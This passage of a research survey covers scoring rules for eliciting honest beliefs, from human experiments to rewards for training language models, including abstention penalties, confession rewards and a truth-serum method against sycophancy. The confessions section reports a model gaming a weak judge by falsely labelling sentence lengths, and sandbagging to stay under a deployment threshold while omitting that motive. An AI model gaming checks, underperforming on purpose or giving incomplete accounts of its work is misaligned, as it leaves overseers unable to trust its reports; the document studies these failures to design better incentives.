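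A bias towards 0.5 can also hide real differences between people. To show this, Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund. Participants added numbers for pay and then chose between a fixed rate per correct answer and a four-person tournament that paid only the winner. In the original, men entered the tournament more often than women who performed equally well, partly because the men were more confident.

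In the new version, 142 students reported the probability that they had come first in their group, with or without payoff information. Without the information, women's reports were 15 percentage points lower than those of men with the same performance. With it, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. Confidence appeared to explain part of the gender gap in tournament entry only when students had no payoff information. Adjusting for confidence reduced that gap from 26 points to 15 among students without the information, but the gap went from 36 points to 38 among those with it.

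The results from the group without payoff information match those of the original study and a later one with 263 participants, which makes the result more credible. But each group had only about 70 people, and the difference between the two confidence gaps is 11 points with a standard error of about 8, so this experiment alone doesn't establish that the payoff information caused the difference.

### What flatness does and does not explain

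The payoffs were equally flat in every treatment of the main experiment. Students who were not given the numbers would also have lost only one percentage point by reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8, yet about 80% of their reports were exactly right. Flat payoffs alone therefore did not cause the false reports, but they meant that students lost little by reporting falsely once something else favoured it. The same applies to a model when something else favours a false report.

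Danz and colleagues use their treatments to estimate how much each cause contributed to false reports at probabilities other than 0.5. About 38% of the false reports made with full information would have occurred without any numbers, so they attribute that share to the task itself. The calculator removed about 25%, which they attribute to trouble combining chances. The remaining 37% came from something else about the incentives. These shares are rough, partly because the calculator's effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.056).

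Their leading explanation for the remainder is hedging. Moving a report from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is Red but raises it by 15 if it is Blue. Someone who wants a decent chance either way may find that trade attractive. It is more tempting near certainty. At a belief of 0.99, reporting 0.89 raises the chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the urn is Blue and lowers it from 99.99% to 98.79% if it is Red.

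A different scoring rule would not remove this temptation. Healy points out in the lecture notes *ExpEcon Methods* (updated in 2026) that every smooth proper rule has the same lopsided trade-off near the honest report. When someone's belief is 0.8, the average score is flat at the honest report only if a small move towards 0.5 gains four times as much on the unlikely outcome as it loses on the likely one.

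The students' comments support more than one explanation. One said they were averse to risk and stayed near 50% to get a 75% chance whichever urn came up, which is hedging. Another believed that 75% on each urn gave the best chance of making the most money, which is wrong unless the probability is 0.5. Measured attitudes to risk did not predict false reports in any treatment. Scores on a short reasoning test predicted them only in the calculator group, where people with higher scores made fewer false reports.

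The explanations also differ in what would fix the problem. Suppose a student gives the unlikely urn a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.2 when comparing payoffs. With those weights, the best report is 0.7 under every strictly proper rule, and a steeper rule or a larger prize would not change it. If the student instead prefers to give moderate answers, that preference competes with the payoff, and a larger prize would reduce its effect.

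### Replications and conflicting results

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards 0.5. Their result makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but they added no new participants to the main experiment. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a study with new participants and real lottery odds, but recruited only 8 of the 140 people planned.

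Danz and colleagues found a similar effect when they paid participants money based on the Brier score. False reports rose from 25.6% without payoff information to 39.2% with it. Their later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), concludes that the most popular methods for eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

The main challenge comes from an unpublished study by Healy and Kagel, *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. It compares the binarized rule with giving people no payoff information and with using a multiple price list. Each of the list's 100 rows offers a choice between $8 if the event happens and $8 with a stated probability, which rises from 1% to 100%. The row where a person switches to the stated probability reveals their belief, and the computer picks one row at random and pays according to their choice. A false report gives the person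 the option they like less in some rows, so they can see why they should report truthfully without having to combine probabilities.

With the binarized rule, 96.6% of individuals correctly reported a known probability of 0.6, compared with 92.1% without payoff information. For a coin flip, the figures were 84.8% and 93.7%. The price list did about as well as the binarized rule overall. Healy and Kagel scaled their binarized rule to match the price list's expected payment, which by the formula in Healy's notes makes it half as steep as the Pittsburgh version. People reported honestly more often than in the Pittsburgh version, even though a false report reduced their expected payment by less.

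Participants also answered in pairs, and the researchers read their chats for signs of deliberate misreporting. On the easy questions under the binarized rule, they found one answer out of 244 that differed from a belief the team had stated. On harder questions, some teams experimented with the payoff calculator, often because they had no idea what the answer was. One team discussing the capital of Australia raised its report from 90 to 100 because the calculator showed a higher chance of winning.

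These results contradict the Pittsburgh experiment less directly than they seem to. The two easy probability questions had answers of 0.5 and 0.6, which left little or no room for reports to move towards the centre. In Pittsburgh, payoff information made almost no difference at 0.5 and had its largest effect at 0.2 and 0.8.

Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh screen was partly responsible, because the payoffs changed as students moved the slider, which may have distracted them from the question. They ran their own online version with about 100 people in each of five groups and concluded that the results depend on the interface. According to Healy's notes, 86% of participants passed a comprehension test when the binarized payoffs appeared on the decision screen, 95% when only the instructions explained them, and 98% when participants got no payoff information. The description treatment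 in Pittsburgh also suggests this, since explaining the rule in words at the start did little harm.

Another of Healy and Kagel's tests shows that honest reports do not prove that a rule works. They paid 60 people under the rule from the first section that rewards exaggeration, where the chance of winning equals the probability a person gave to the outcome that occurred. When the known probability is 0.6, an honest report wins 52% of the time and a report of 1 wins 60%, but 89.8% of individuals and all 30 teams reported 0.6. They conclude that people are not very sensitive to these incentives and seem to dislike lying.

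### Which explanations could apply to a language model

Training can use a scoring rule to calculate a model's rewards without ever showing the model the rule, or a prompt can describe the rule to the model.

In the first case, the human explanations mostly do not apply. Reinforcement learning favours reports with a higher average reward, so a hedged report gains nothing from having more equal payoffs across outcomes. The model also does not have to combine probabilities, because the algorithm averages rewards over many samples. The starting model could still hedge if it had learned to do so from human writing, and a KL penalty would help preserve the habit.

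Group normalisation can accidentally change the weights of the outcomes, much like a student who overweights the unlikely urn, except that it pushes reports away from 0.5. The feedback treatment is the closest human parallel to reinforcement learning because students reported repeatedly and saw what each report earned. However, they could also reason about the rule, and they had far fewer rounds to learn from.

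If the prompt describes the scoring rule, every explanation for people's false reports could also apply to a model. It might choose a report that balances its payoffs, combine the chances incorrectly, or treat the payoff table as a hint about the answer. It might also calculate correctly that honesty is best. If training used such prompts, the reward would only weakly correct a small hedge.

The experiments above involved only people, so they do not show which of these a model would do. To find out, a developer can run the Pittsburgh comparison on the model. The questions should have known probabilities across the whole scale, including values near 0 and 1. The developer should ask each question with several prompts: a plain request for an honest probability, the same request with a statement that honesty scores best, and versions that add the formula or the full payoff table. Errors towards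 0.5 should be counted separately from errors towards the ends, because the two can cancel in an average.

A model may copy a probability that appears in the prompt, so the test should also include factual questions and compare the model's reports with its success rate over repeated attempts. Asking the model to choose among the payoff pairs alone would show whether it can find the best one. If the payoff table makes reports worse, the developer can leave it out of the prompt and still use the same rule to calculate the reward.

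## Whether higher pay or a steeper rule improves people's reports

Experiments give little support for the idea that higher pay or a steeper scoring rule makes people's reports more truthful, though both should help if people misreport because honesty earns barely more than a small lie. Higher pay makes people spend longer on a task and answer less erratically, but in one experiment it also moved their reports much further from the truth. Comparisons of scoring rules often contradict each other. Many of these problems come from people's dislike of risk, which does not apply to a model trained on its average reward.

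### The dispute over cheap mistakes

Economists were already arguing in the 1980s about flat payoffs in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. In laboratory versions, people usually bid more than theory predicts for someone who is indifferent to risk. In *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* (1989), Glenn Harrison argued that these deviations looked large when measured in bids but reduced expected earnings very little, so he considered them weak evidence against the theory.

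Suppose four people bid for an item, and each person's private value for it is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $10. If one bidder values it at $8 and the other three bid three-quarters of their values, as the theory predicts, that bidder's best bid is $6, which earns an average profit of $1.02. A bid of $6.40 earns $0.99 on average, so an error of 40 cents costs only 3 cents.

In 1992 the *American Economic Review* published four comments and a reply by Harrison. One objection was that most of the errors went in the same direction. In the example, bidding $5.60 costs 2.5 cents, about the same as bidding $6.40, so flat payoffs can explain why bids scatter but not why they are too high. Something else has to push bids up, just as a competing pull has to move a report away from the truth. Merlo and Schotter argued that flatness matters much more for people who learn by trial and error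 than for those who work out the best bid in advance. Reinforcement learning is trial and error, so by this argument flat payoffs should affect a trained model more than a person who understands the rule.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) later compared two auctions with the same predicted bids but different costs of bidding too high. People overbid in both, but less when overbidding cost more. The steeper penalty therefore reduced overbidding but did not remove its cause.

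Harrison's argument also applies to honest behaviour. If a false report would barely have reduced the payment, an honest report is weak evidence that the payment caused the honesty.

### A score against a flat fee

Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, tested whether paying people by score improves their effort and accuracy. At the University of Amsterdam, they showed participants 20 wheels of fortune, each with unknown proportions of blue and yellow. Participants could watch up to 20 spins of each wheel, at just over three seconds a spin, before estimating the chance that it would land on blue. The researchers paid 23 people according to their quadratic (Brier) scores and 33 people a flat fee.

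The two groups watched a similar number of spins and made similarly accurate estimates, with no statistically significant difference overall. On three wheels with fairly extreme proportions, the flat-fee group's estimates would have earned more under the quadratic score than those of the group paid by score. The researchers had excluded four people who misunderstood the task, all from the group paid by score, which had received longer instructions.

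The amounts at stake were very small. At the paper's exchange rate, a person whose estimate was off by 0.10 lost about half a US cent. Watching 20 spins instead of 10 took another half minute and raised expected pay by about a third of a cent for someone who used the evidence perfectly. People in both groups watched many spins anyway, so they must have had other reasons to try. The experiment therefore shows that people can work hard without a score, but it gives little evidence about what a larger payment would do.

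Sonnemans and Offerman suggest that participants may have enjoyed the task, and that an unpaid question might get less attention if it competed with a paid one. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of methods for eliciting beliefs, describes an earlier experiment in which half the participants said they would have reported different beliefs without incentives, and many of them would have chosen an easier answer.

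### A month's income for the right answer

*Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested much larger payments with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions without a bonus, then two questions of another kind with a bonus of either $1.30 or $130. One of the second two questions was picked at random, and the student was paid the bonus if their answer to it was correct. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

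The questions came from four well-known tests of reasoning. One consisted of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as finding the price of a ball when a bat costs 100 shillings more and the two together cost 110. Another asked how likely a disease or other event was, given how common it was and a piece of evidence. In a third, students chose which cards to turn over to check a rule. The researchers gave the second and third tests in both an abstract and a more intuitive form. The table shows the results in percentage points, with the upper end of the 95% confidence interval in the last column.

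| Test | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus | Largest plausible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting puzzles | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
| Judging probability, abstract | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Judging probability, intuitive | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Checking a rule, abstract | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |
| Checking a rule, intuitive | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |

Only the gain on the puzzles was statistically significant. The fourth test measured whether an irrelevant number influenced students' estimates, and the larger bonus made almost no difference to that either. Yet students spent 39% longer on the questions when the bonus was large, so they did respond to it. A group of 68 researchers and students had predicted that the large bonus would raise performance by about 25% over the small one.

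Flat payoffs cannot explain these failures, because people who answered wrong lost the whole bonus. On the probability questions, they earned it only if their answer was within two percentage points of the correct one. Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people resist a tempting answer but doesn't give them a method they lack.

A model can also report a wrong belief because it lacks a method for reaching a better one, and a larger honesty reward does not directly provide that method. Training can still achieve more than a one-off bonus, because it changes the model itself over many attempts.

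### Why more pay can make reports worse

Armantier and Treich (2010) found in *Eliciting Beliefs* that higher pay made reports less accurate. Their experiment, published in 2013, took place in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. Participants chose payments for 30 events that depended on two ten-sided dice, and each choice corresponded to a reported probability under the quadratic score. The researchers paid for one event, picked at random. The highest possible payment was about $9 for one group and $88 for another. The $88 was slightly more than a typical graduate's starting monthly salary. A third group made the same choices as the $88 group but knew they would receive a flat fee of about $7.

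For each group, the researchers fitted a curve of reported against true probability. The table shows the report each curve gives for a true probability of 90%, for the simplest events. The last column is the standard deviation of the remaining variation in reports, in percentage points.

| Payment | People | Report when the truth is 90% | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, imagined stakes | 48 | 88% | 13.3 |
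| Up to $9 | 43 | 84% | 10.7 |
| Up to $88 | 43 | 67% | 9.7 |

Higher pay made the reports more consistent and much more biased. Two of the ten simplest events had probabilities of 3% and 5%, so an honest participant would have given two reports close to 0 or 1. Participants gave an average of 2.1 such reports with the flat fee, 1.1 with normal pay and 0.02 with high pay.

At 90%, the bias also cost someone who followed the fitted curve about 3 cents on average with normal pay and $4.70 with high pay. In return, the high-pay report raised their payment if the event did not happen from about $17 to $48.

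An example shows why a larger payment can have this effect. Suppose someone believes an event has probability 0.8 and reports q. They receive $10 × (1 − (1 − q)²) if the event happens and $10 × (1 − q²) if it doesn't. Their satisfaction is highest at $20 and falls with the square of the distance below that. The next table gives their best report for these payments and for payments twice as large.

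| Highest payment | Report | If it happens | If it does not | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.80, honest | $9.60 | $3.60 | $8.40 |
| $10 | 0.735, best for this person | $9.30 | $4.60 | $8.36 |
| $20 | 0.80, honest | $19.20 | $7.20 | $16.80 |
| $20 | 0.61, best for this person | $16.96 | $12.56 | $16.08 |

A report closer to 0.5 makes the two possible payments more equal, so any dislike of risk gives people a reason to move toward 0.5 instead of reporting truthfully. Unlike the bonus for agreeing with a user, the incentive to move toward 0.5 comes from the honesty payment itself and grows with it.

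Suppose a person values a payment at its average minus r/2 times its variance, where r measures their dislike of risk. In the notation of the earlier sections, the gap between the two payments is k·G′(q), so the variance is p(1 − p)·k²·G′(q)². Setting the slope of the person's total to zero gives

p − q = r·k·p(1 − p)·G′(q).

For a fixed r, a larger k increases the bias but reduces the shift b/(k·w) from an outside pull. The steepness w cancels out of the bias because it multiplies both the penalty for misreporting and the reduction in risk. A steeper rule can even increase the bias. For the usual symmetric rules, G′(p) is the total steepness between 0.5 and p, so adding steepness there widens the gap between the payments.

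In practice r may fall as people earn more. Armantier and Treich prove that the effect of higher pay depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly people dislike risks of a given percentage of their income. If relative risk aversion rises with income, as in the example, higher pay moves reports towards 0.5. If it stays constant, pay has no effect, and if it falls, higher pay makes reports more honest. Their participants behaved as if their relative risk aversion rose with income.

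Risk aversion does not explain the whole bias. Reports were also closer to 0.5 when the probability was harder to work out, for example when it depended on the sum of the two dice. Standard theory predicts no such difference, because the payments were the same.

Outside stakes can also bias people's reports. Two further groups, of 41 and 44 people, had normal pay plus a bonus of about $4 or $18 if the event happened, whatever they had reported. At a true probability of 90%, the fitted reports fell from 84% without a bonus to 79% with the smaller bonus and 74% with the larger one. People seem to have insured themselves against missing the bonus by lowering their reports, which earned them more if the event did not happen. The bonus would not bias a person or model maximizing average reward, because it does not depend on the report.

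### Correcting the reports afterwards

Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, correct people's reports instead of changing the payment. They first collect a person's reports for events with known probabilities, which gives a curve of report against belief. They then use the curve to infer the person's beliefs from their reports about events whose probabilities are unknown. On the high-pay curve from Burkina Faso, for example, a report of 67% would indicate a belief of 90%.

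Sonnemans and Offerman had tried an early version of this in Amsterdam. Participants chose among pairs of payments for known probabilities, and the researchers used the choices to correct their reports on another task. One participant's choices were equivalent to reporting 62.5% when the known probability was 60% and 77.5% when it was 70%, so the researchers converted that person's report of 70% to a belief of 65%. For the 18 people with usable correction curves, the average report changed only from 60.8% to 60.3%. The payments were tiny, and the formula predicts little bias from risk aversion at that size.

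The correction fails when many different beliefs lead to the same report. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, explain why this often happens at 0.5. Under the quadratic score, a report of 0.5 pays the same whatever happens, while any other report pays more for one outcome than the other. Someone who counts a loss relative to that sure payment twice as heavily as a gain will report 0.5 for every belief between one-third and two-thirds, because raising the report is worthwhile only if the event is at least twice as likely as its opposite. For such a person, the payoff peaks sharply at 0.5, and multiplying all the payments by ten doesn't move the peak.

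Two adjusted quadratic rules are meant to remove this peak. Offerman and Palley shrink the part of the payment that people experience as a loss. In the example, halving the losses would restore honest reporting. Schlag and colleagues report that participants paid this way correctly reproduced probabilities the experimenters had given them. Kothiyal and colleagues add a fixed amount to the payment for one outcome, so that it always pays at least as much as the other. This doesn't change the best report for someone who maximizes average earnings. Other people's reports may still be biased, but different beliefs now lead to different reports, so the correction works again.

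Developers can similarly plot a model's stated confidence against its success rate and adjust later reports to match. This works only if the bias is stable, so a single curve for all users would miss sycophantic shifts that cancel out on average.

### Comparing one rule with another

Some experiments suggest that it matters whether a rule is proper. Nelson and Bessler (1989) compared the quadratic score with a linear one, which rewards exaggeration, and found that people learned to exploit the linear rule over repeated forecasts. Palfrey and Wang (2009) asked observers to predict how other people would play a game, and got more reliable forecasts with the quadratic and log scores than with the linear score. But an experiment by Phillips and Edwards (1966) favoured the linear score.

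There is much less evidence that a steeper proper rule improves reports. Schlag and colleagues cite a 1973 experiment by Jensen and Peterson in which steeper incentives made reports less extreme, as they did in Burkina Faso. The survey concludes that when reports differ between proper rules, the differences usually fit risk aversion, which would move reports closer to 0.5, whereas steepness alone would make them more accurate.

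Hossain and Okui (2013) tried to remove risk aversion from the comparison. In their experiments, the binarized rule produced reports closer to the true probabilities than the quadratic score paid in money. Both versions are equally steep in their own units, so any benefit came from the form of payment. Danz and colleagues later found that displaying the binarized payoffs increased false reports, which makes this advantage less certain.

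Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule online with a price-based method and with asking people for their beliefs without incentives. According to a summary of the study, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, neither payment method improved average accuracy. Participants took longer with both methods and found them harder. The binarized rule also produced systematically larger errors than asking without incentives. People who were good with numbers made fewer errors under the price-based method, but not under the binarized rule.

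The random-partitions method is another proposal, designed for questions with many possible outcomes, such as next year's inflation rate. It groups the outcomes at random and offers a prize, which the person is more likely to win the closer their report is to their belief. Its inventor argues that for such questions it gives a much stronger incentive for honesty than the quadratic score. That argument is about the size of the incentive, but the online comparison suggests that a stronger incentive can fail if people find the method hard to understand.

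The experiments also measure accuracy in different ways, which may explain some of the contradictions. Researchers cannot observe a person's belief, so some tell participants the true probability, while others compare reports with actual outcomes or with participants' own decisions. Schlag and colleagues consider telling participants the probability the least problematic approach. Comparing reports with outcomes can favour the wrong method, because an honest report of a mistaken belief counts as an error. When overconfident people are also risk-averse, their risk aversion may offset their overconfidence by pulling their reports towards 0.5, which brings the reports closer to the outcomes but further from their beliefs.

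### What applies to trained models

Some of these results, such as the advantage of proper rules over linear ones, follow from the shape of the payoff and apply to anyone or anything that maximizes average reward. The effects of risk aversion and confusing payment rules depend on human psychology, so they mostly do not apply to a model unless its prompt describes the payoffs or it has learned similar habits from human writing.

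The failure of high pay in Burkina Faso is therefore no reason to keep a model's honesty reward small, although the limit on the ratio of the honesty reward to the correctness reward still applies.

| Study | What it supports | Does it apply to reward training? |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnemans and Offerman | Very small score payments add no detectable effort or accuracy over a flat fee | No, because people had other reasons to try |
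| Enke and colleagues | A bonus 100 times larger adds effort but removes few reasoning errors | Partly, because reward alone does not supply a missing method, but training can change skills |
| Armantier and Treich | Tenfold pay reduces noise and increases bias towards 0.5 | No, if training maximizes average reward |
| Goeree, Holt and Palfrey | People make an error less often when it costs more | Yes, this follows from the payoff |
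| Nelson and Bessler; Palfrey and Wang | Proper rules work better than a linear rule | Yes, especially with repeated feedback |
| Jensen and Peterson | Steeper incentives can make reports less extreme | No, if risk aversion is the cause |
| Hossain and Okui | Paying with a chance of a prize can reduce bias from risk aversion | No, because average reward already ignores risk |
| Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon | Complex payment rules can do worse than simply asking | Only if the prompt explains the rule |
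| Offerman and Palley | Shrinking perceived losses can stop reports bunching at 0.5 | No, unless the model has learned a similar habit |

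## Rewarding honesty in answers that are not probabilities

Most of what language models write doesn't include a probability. A model asserts something, declines to answer or describes its own work, so a developer who wants honesty has to reward the text itself. The developer can reward the model for abstaining, have a judge grade the answer, or compare the answer with others. These rewards are also flat, though in different places, and a judge's mistakes can give the highest reward to an answer other than the honest one.

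### The right to abstain

If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess never scores less than "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for an error, and stating this rule in the question. With a threshold t of 0.75, for example, an error scores −3. They designed the rule for testing models, but a developer can use the same numbers as a training reward.

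A model with belief p that answers can expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Abstaining earns 0, so this is also the gain from answering. With t = 0.75 it looks like this:

| Belief | Average reward for answering | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.20 | Abstain |
| 0.74 | −0.04 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 0.80 | +0.20 | Answer |
| 0.99 | +0.96 | Answer |

On one question, the loss from a wrong decision near the threshold is proportional to the distance between the model's belief and the threshold, not to the square of that distance. But the average loss over questions is proportional to the square of the error in the model's threshold. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and it answers whenever its belief is above t − s instead of t. A larger s increases both the number of questions it answers when it should abstain and the average loss on each,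 so the average loss over all questions is s²/(2(1 − t)). If the model answers from 0.70 upwards instead of 0.75, it loses an average of 0.005 per question.

If raters add a small bonus of 0.1 whenever the model gives an answer, the best cutoff therefore falls from 0.75 to 0.725. Small mistakes are also hard to detect because scores are noisy, as they are with scoring rules. If the model gives its answer a 0.74 chance of being right, answering scores either 1 or −3, with an average loss of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 1.75. It takes about 1,900 such answers for the standard error of the average score to fall to 0.04.

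Away from the threshold, the reward does not distinguish between levels of confidence. Beliefs of 0.80 and 0.99 call for the same action, so the model gains nothing by telling the user which one it holds.

Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four averaged below 0 because fewer than 75% and 90%, respectively, of the answers they gave were right. They would have scored higher by never answering. Stating the rule in the prompt helped. With a penalty of 1 for errors, mentioning the penalty raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18.

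Training a model to follow a stated threshold has proved difficult. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model's decisions were insensitive to the threshold in the prompt after reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a new method for this task and notes that an earlier one did not produce different behaviour for different thresholds. Models can also be too cautious, as in another experiment cited in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, where GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

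Training can also make a model abstain on everything. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and t is 0.5. Answering earns −0.4 on average, so training makes abstaining more likely, even on questions the model could have answered. Once every sampled output abstains, they all earn 0, so every advantage is 0 and the reward no longer changes the model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) links this kind of collapse to a failure of the KL penalty as well, so a developer can't rely on that penalty to get the model answering again.

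### Paying for hedged answers

A developer can restore the distinction between 0.80 and 0.99 by averaging over many thresholds. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) took this route because training with randomly chosen thresholds was unstable. The model states a confidence q, and the developer scores it as if it had answered at every threshold below q and abstained at every threshold above q. If v(t) is the weight on threshold t, the average reward at belief p is

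∫ v(t) · (p − t)/(1 − t) dt, from t = 0 to t = q.

The slope of the expected reward with respect to q is v(q)·(p − q)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below the belief p, zero at p and negative above it. The honest report is therefore best, and the scoring rule is strictly proper if every threshold has some weight. Like other smooth proper rules, it is flat near the belief, and the factor v(q)/(1 − q) determines how quickly it steepens on either side. Weights of 2(1 − t) give the Brier score plus 1 for a right answer, and equal weights give the Brier-log hybrid from the section on reward size. Tan and colleagues also proved the converse, that every smooth reward a model can't game by giving up is an average of this kind, apart from fixed amounts for right and wrong answers.

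The same method works for words if the developer decides what each phrase should mean. Suppose "probably" should cover beliefs from 0.5 to 0.9, and a plain assertion anything higher. It is easier here to use an equivalent form of the rule that Kalai and colleagues give, in which abstaining earns t and an error earns 0. Averaging the thresholds 0.5 and 0.9 gives these rewards:

| Answer | If X is right | If X is wrong | Average at 0.40 | Average at 0.80 | Average at 0.95 |
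|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "Probably X" | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| "X" | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Each phrase has the highest expected reward in its own range, but only by a small margin near the boundaries. At a belief of 0.89, leaving out "probably" lowers the expected reward by just 0.005. If raters give plain assertions an extra 0.05, the model maximizes its expected reward by dropping "probably" at every belief above 0.80 instead of 0.90.

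### Confessions with their own reward

Abstention rewards need a known right answer, but many dishonest answers concern something else, such as whether the model followed its instructions or cheated on a test. In December 2025, eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* reported on a proof of concept for such cases. After its main answer, the model writes a confession that lists the objectives the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and names any uncertainties or conflicts. A judge model grades the confession for honesty alone. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-5 on ordinary tasks, but 25% of the time they trained it on the confession instead.

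The separate reward removes an incentive to hide cheating, because a model that admits to cheating on a task keeps whatever reward the cheating earned. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in and still keep the proceeds.

They argue that honesty is also the easiest way to earn the confession reward, even from a judge that a model can fool. If the judge would accept a lie half the time, honesty still earns more as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. The judge usually should, because checking an admitted fault is easier than finding a hidden one.

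One experiment deliberately used the same weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set an exact word count for each sentence, such as 12 words and then 18. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence whatever its real length. Over training, the judge got worse at spotting answers that broke the rule, but the confessions became more accurate, reaching nearly 100%.

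In later tests on unfamiliar tasks, training mainly changed what the model wrote after it had misbehaved. The model became more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failed objective and less likely to write that it was unsure. When it had behaved well, its confessions were mostly accurate even before training.

The exception was a test for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, its confessions appeared to get worse, but Barak and colleagues read them and found that most of the apparent failures were borderline. The model admitted submitting wrong answers, but not that it had done so to stay under the limit.

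### Omissions smaller than the judge's noise

A judge might barely lower its grade for such an omission. Suppose it grades confessions from 0 to 1, and its grades for the same text vary with a standard deviation of 0.10. If leaving out the motive lowers the average grade by 0.02, the difference in grade between a full and a partial confession has a standard deviation of 0.14, seven times the average difference. Averaging about 50 comparisons reduces the standard error to 0.02, the same size as the average difference. If the omission lowers the average grade by only 0.002, reducing the standard error to that size takes about 5,000 comparisons.

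A small competing incentive is more dangerous than noise because more data does not remove it. If the judge accepts a full confession 95% of the time and one with a small omission 94% of the time, the full confession earns only 0.01 more on average. A length penalty that takes off 0.03 for the extra sentence would then make the partial confession earn more, however many grades the developer collects. The argument about fooling the judge gives little protection here, because it compares an honest confession with an outright lie, where the margin can be large.

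Coarse grades can fail to reflect an omission at all. If a judge always gives 8 out of 10 to an answer whether or not it includes a particular fact, the model has no incentive to include that fact. Some randomness in the grades can help, since a judge whose grades vary between 7 and 8 may give 8 a little more often to the full answer.

Unlike a smooth proper scoring rule, a judge's grade does not have to be flat near the truth. A developer can have the judge subtract a fixed amount for each undisclosed fault, so that even the first omission lowers the grade by the full amount. The list of objectives in a confession suits this kind of grading, but it works only for faults that someone thought to list. Barak and colleagues concede that a model might answer their questions honestly without being honest about things they did not know to ask about.

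Averaging several grades for each confession reduces the noise, but it does nothing about a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### Comparing an answer with the model's other answers

A third approach needs neither a right answer nor a judge. Mytsyk and colleagues, whose reward against sycophancy was mentioned earlier, used the Bayesian truth serum. The psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed this method for surveys in 2004. It rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

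For each true-or-false question, the model received a prompt that included a user's opinion, and the researchers sampled 64 responses. Each response gave an answer and predicted what percentage of people would answer "true". The reward has two parts:

- The information score is the logarithm of an answer's actual share of the group divided by its predicted share (a geometric average of the predictions).
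- The prediction score is highest when a response predicts the group's answers correctly. It is a form of the log score.

Suppose the user believes "true". Of 64 responses, 24 agree with the user and 40 answer "false", while the average prediction was an even split. An answer of "false" then has an information score of ln(0.625/0.5) = 0.22, and "true" has a score of ln(0.375/0.5) = −0.29.

Mytsyk and colleagues make three assumptions to prove that honesty earns a higher reward. First, the responses behave like people who share the same background beliefs and each receive a private, independent hint of what the model believes. Second, each hint reveals something about the others. Third, a response either reports its hint or ignores it and repeats the user's view. Under these assumptions, a sycophantic answer receives a lower reward on average than an honest one if the group of responses is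 large enough. The researchers do not prove that training with these rewards reduces sycophancy.

The result is also an average over questions. In one of the paper's examples, there is no way to predict, when a response is generated, which way the group will lean. Always repeating the user's view earns 0.59 if 90% of honest responses would agree with the user anyway, but −1.61 if only 10% would. Honesty earns 0.37 in both cases.

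This reward is flat in two places. When the predictions in the responses are accurate, each answer's actual share matches its predicted share, and both answers have an information score near 0. When every response repeats the user's view and includes a confident prediction that all of them will, every response earns exactly 0, so the reward does not correct a completely sycophantic group.

The main experiment trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 800 questions and tested it on 100 others. Answer flips under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%, as mentioned earlier, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The researchers also trained the same model with parts of the reward and with alternatives:

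| Reward | Change in answer flips, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19.0 |
| Information score only | +24.5 |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 |
| Known right answers | −18.0 |
| Peer truth serum | −15.0 |
| Robust truth serum | +11.3 |
| Robust truth serum, randomised | +0.2 |

The full reward did about as well as training on known right answers. The theory explains why the information score fails when used alone, but not why the prediction score works when used alone. Without the prediction score, nothing keeps the predictions accurate, but the prediction score does not depend on the response's own answer.

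The robust versions have stronger guarantees of honesty in small groups, yet they failed. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the successful rewards work because they are larger for rarer answers. They also offer a simpler explanation: the robust versions score each response against only two others instead of the whole group. This makes their rewards much noisier, and noise can obscure the advantage of the truthful answer even when that answer has the highest expected reward.

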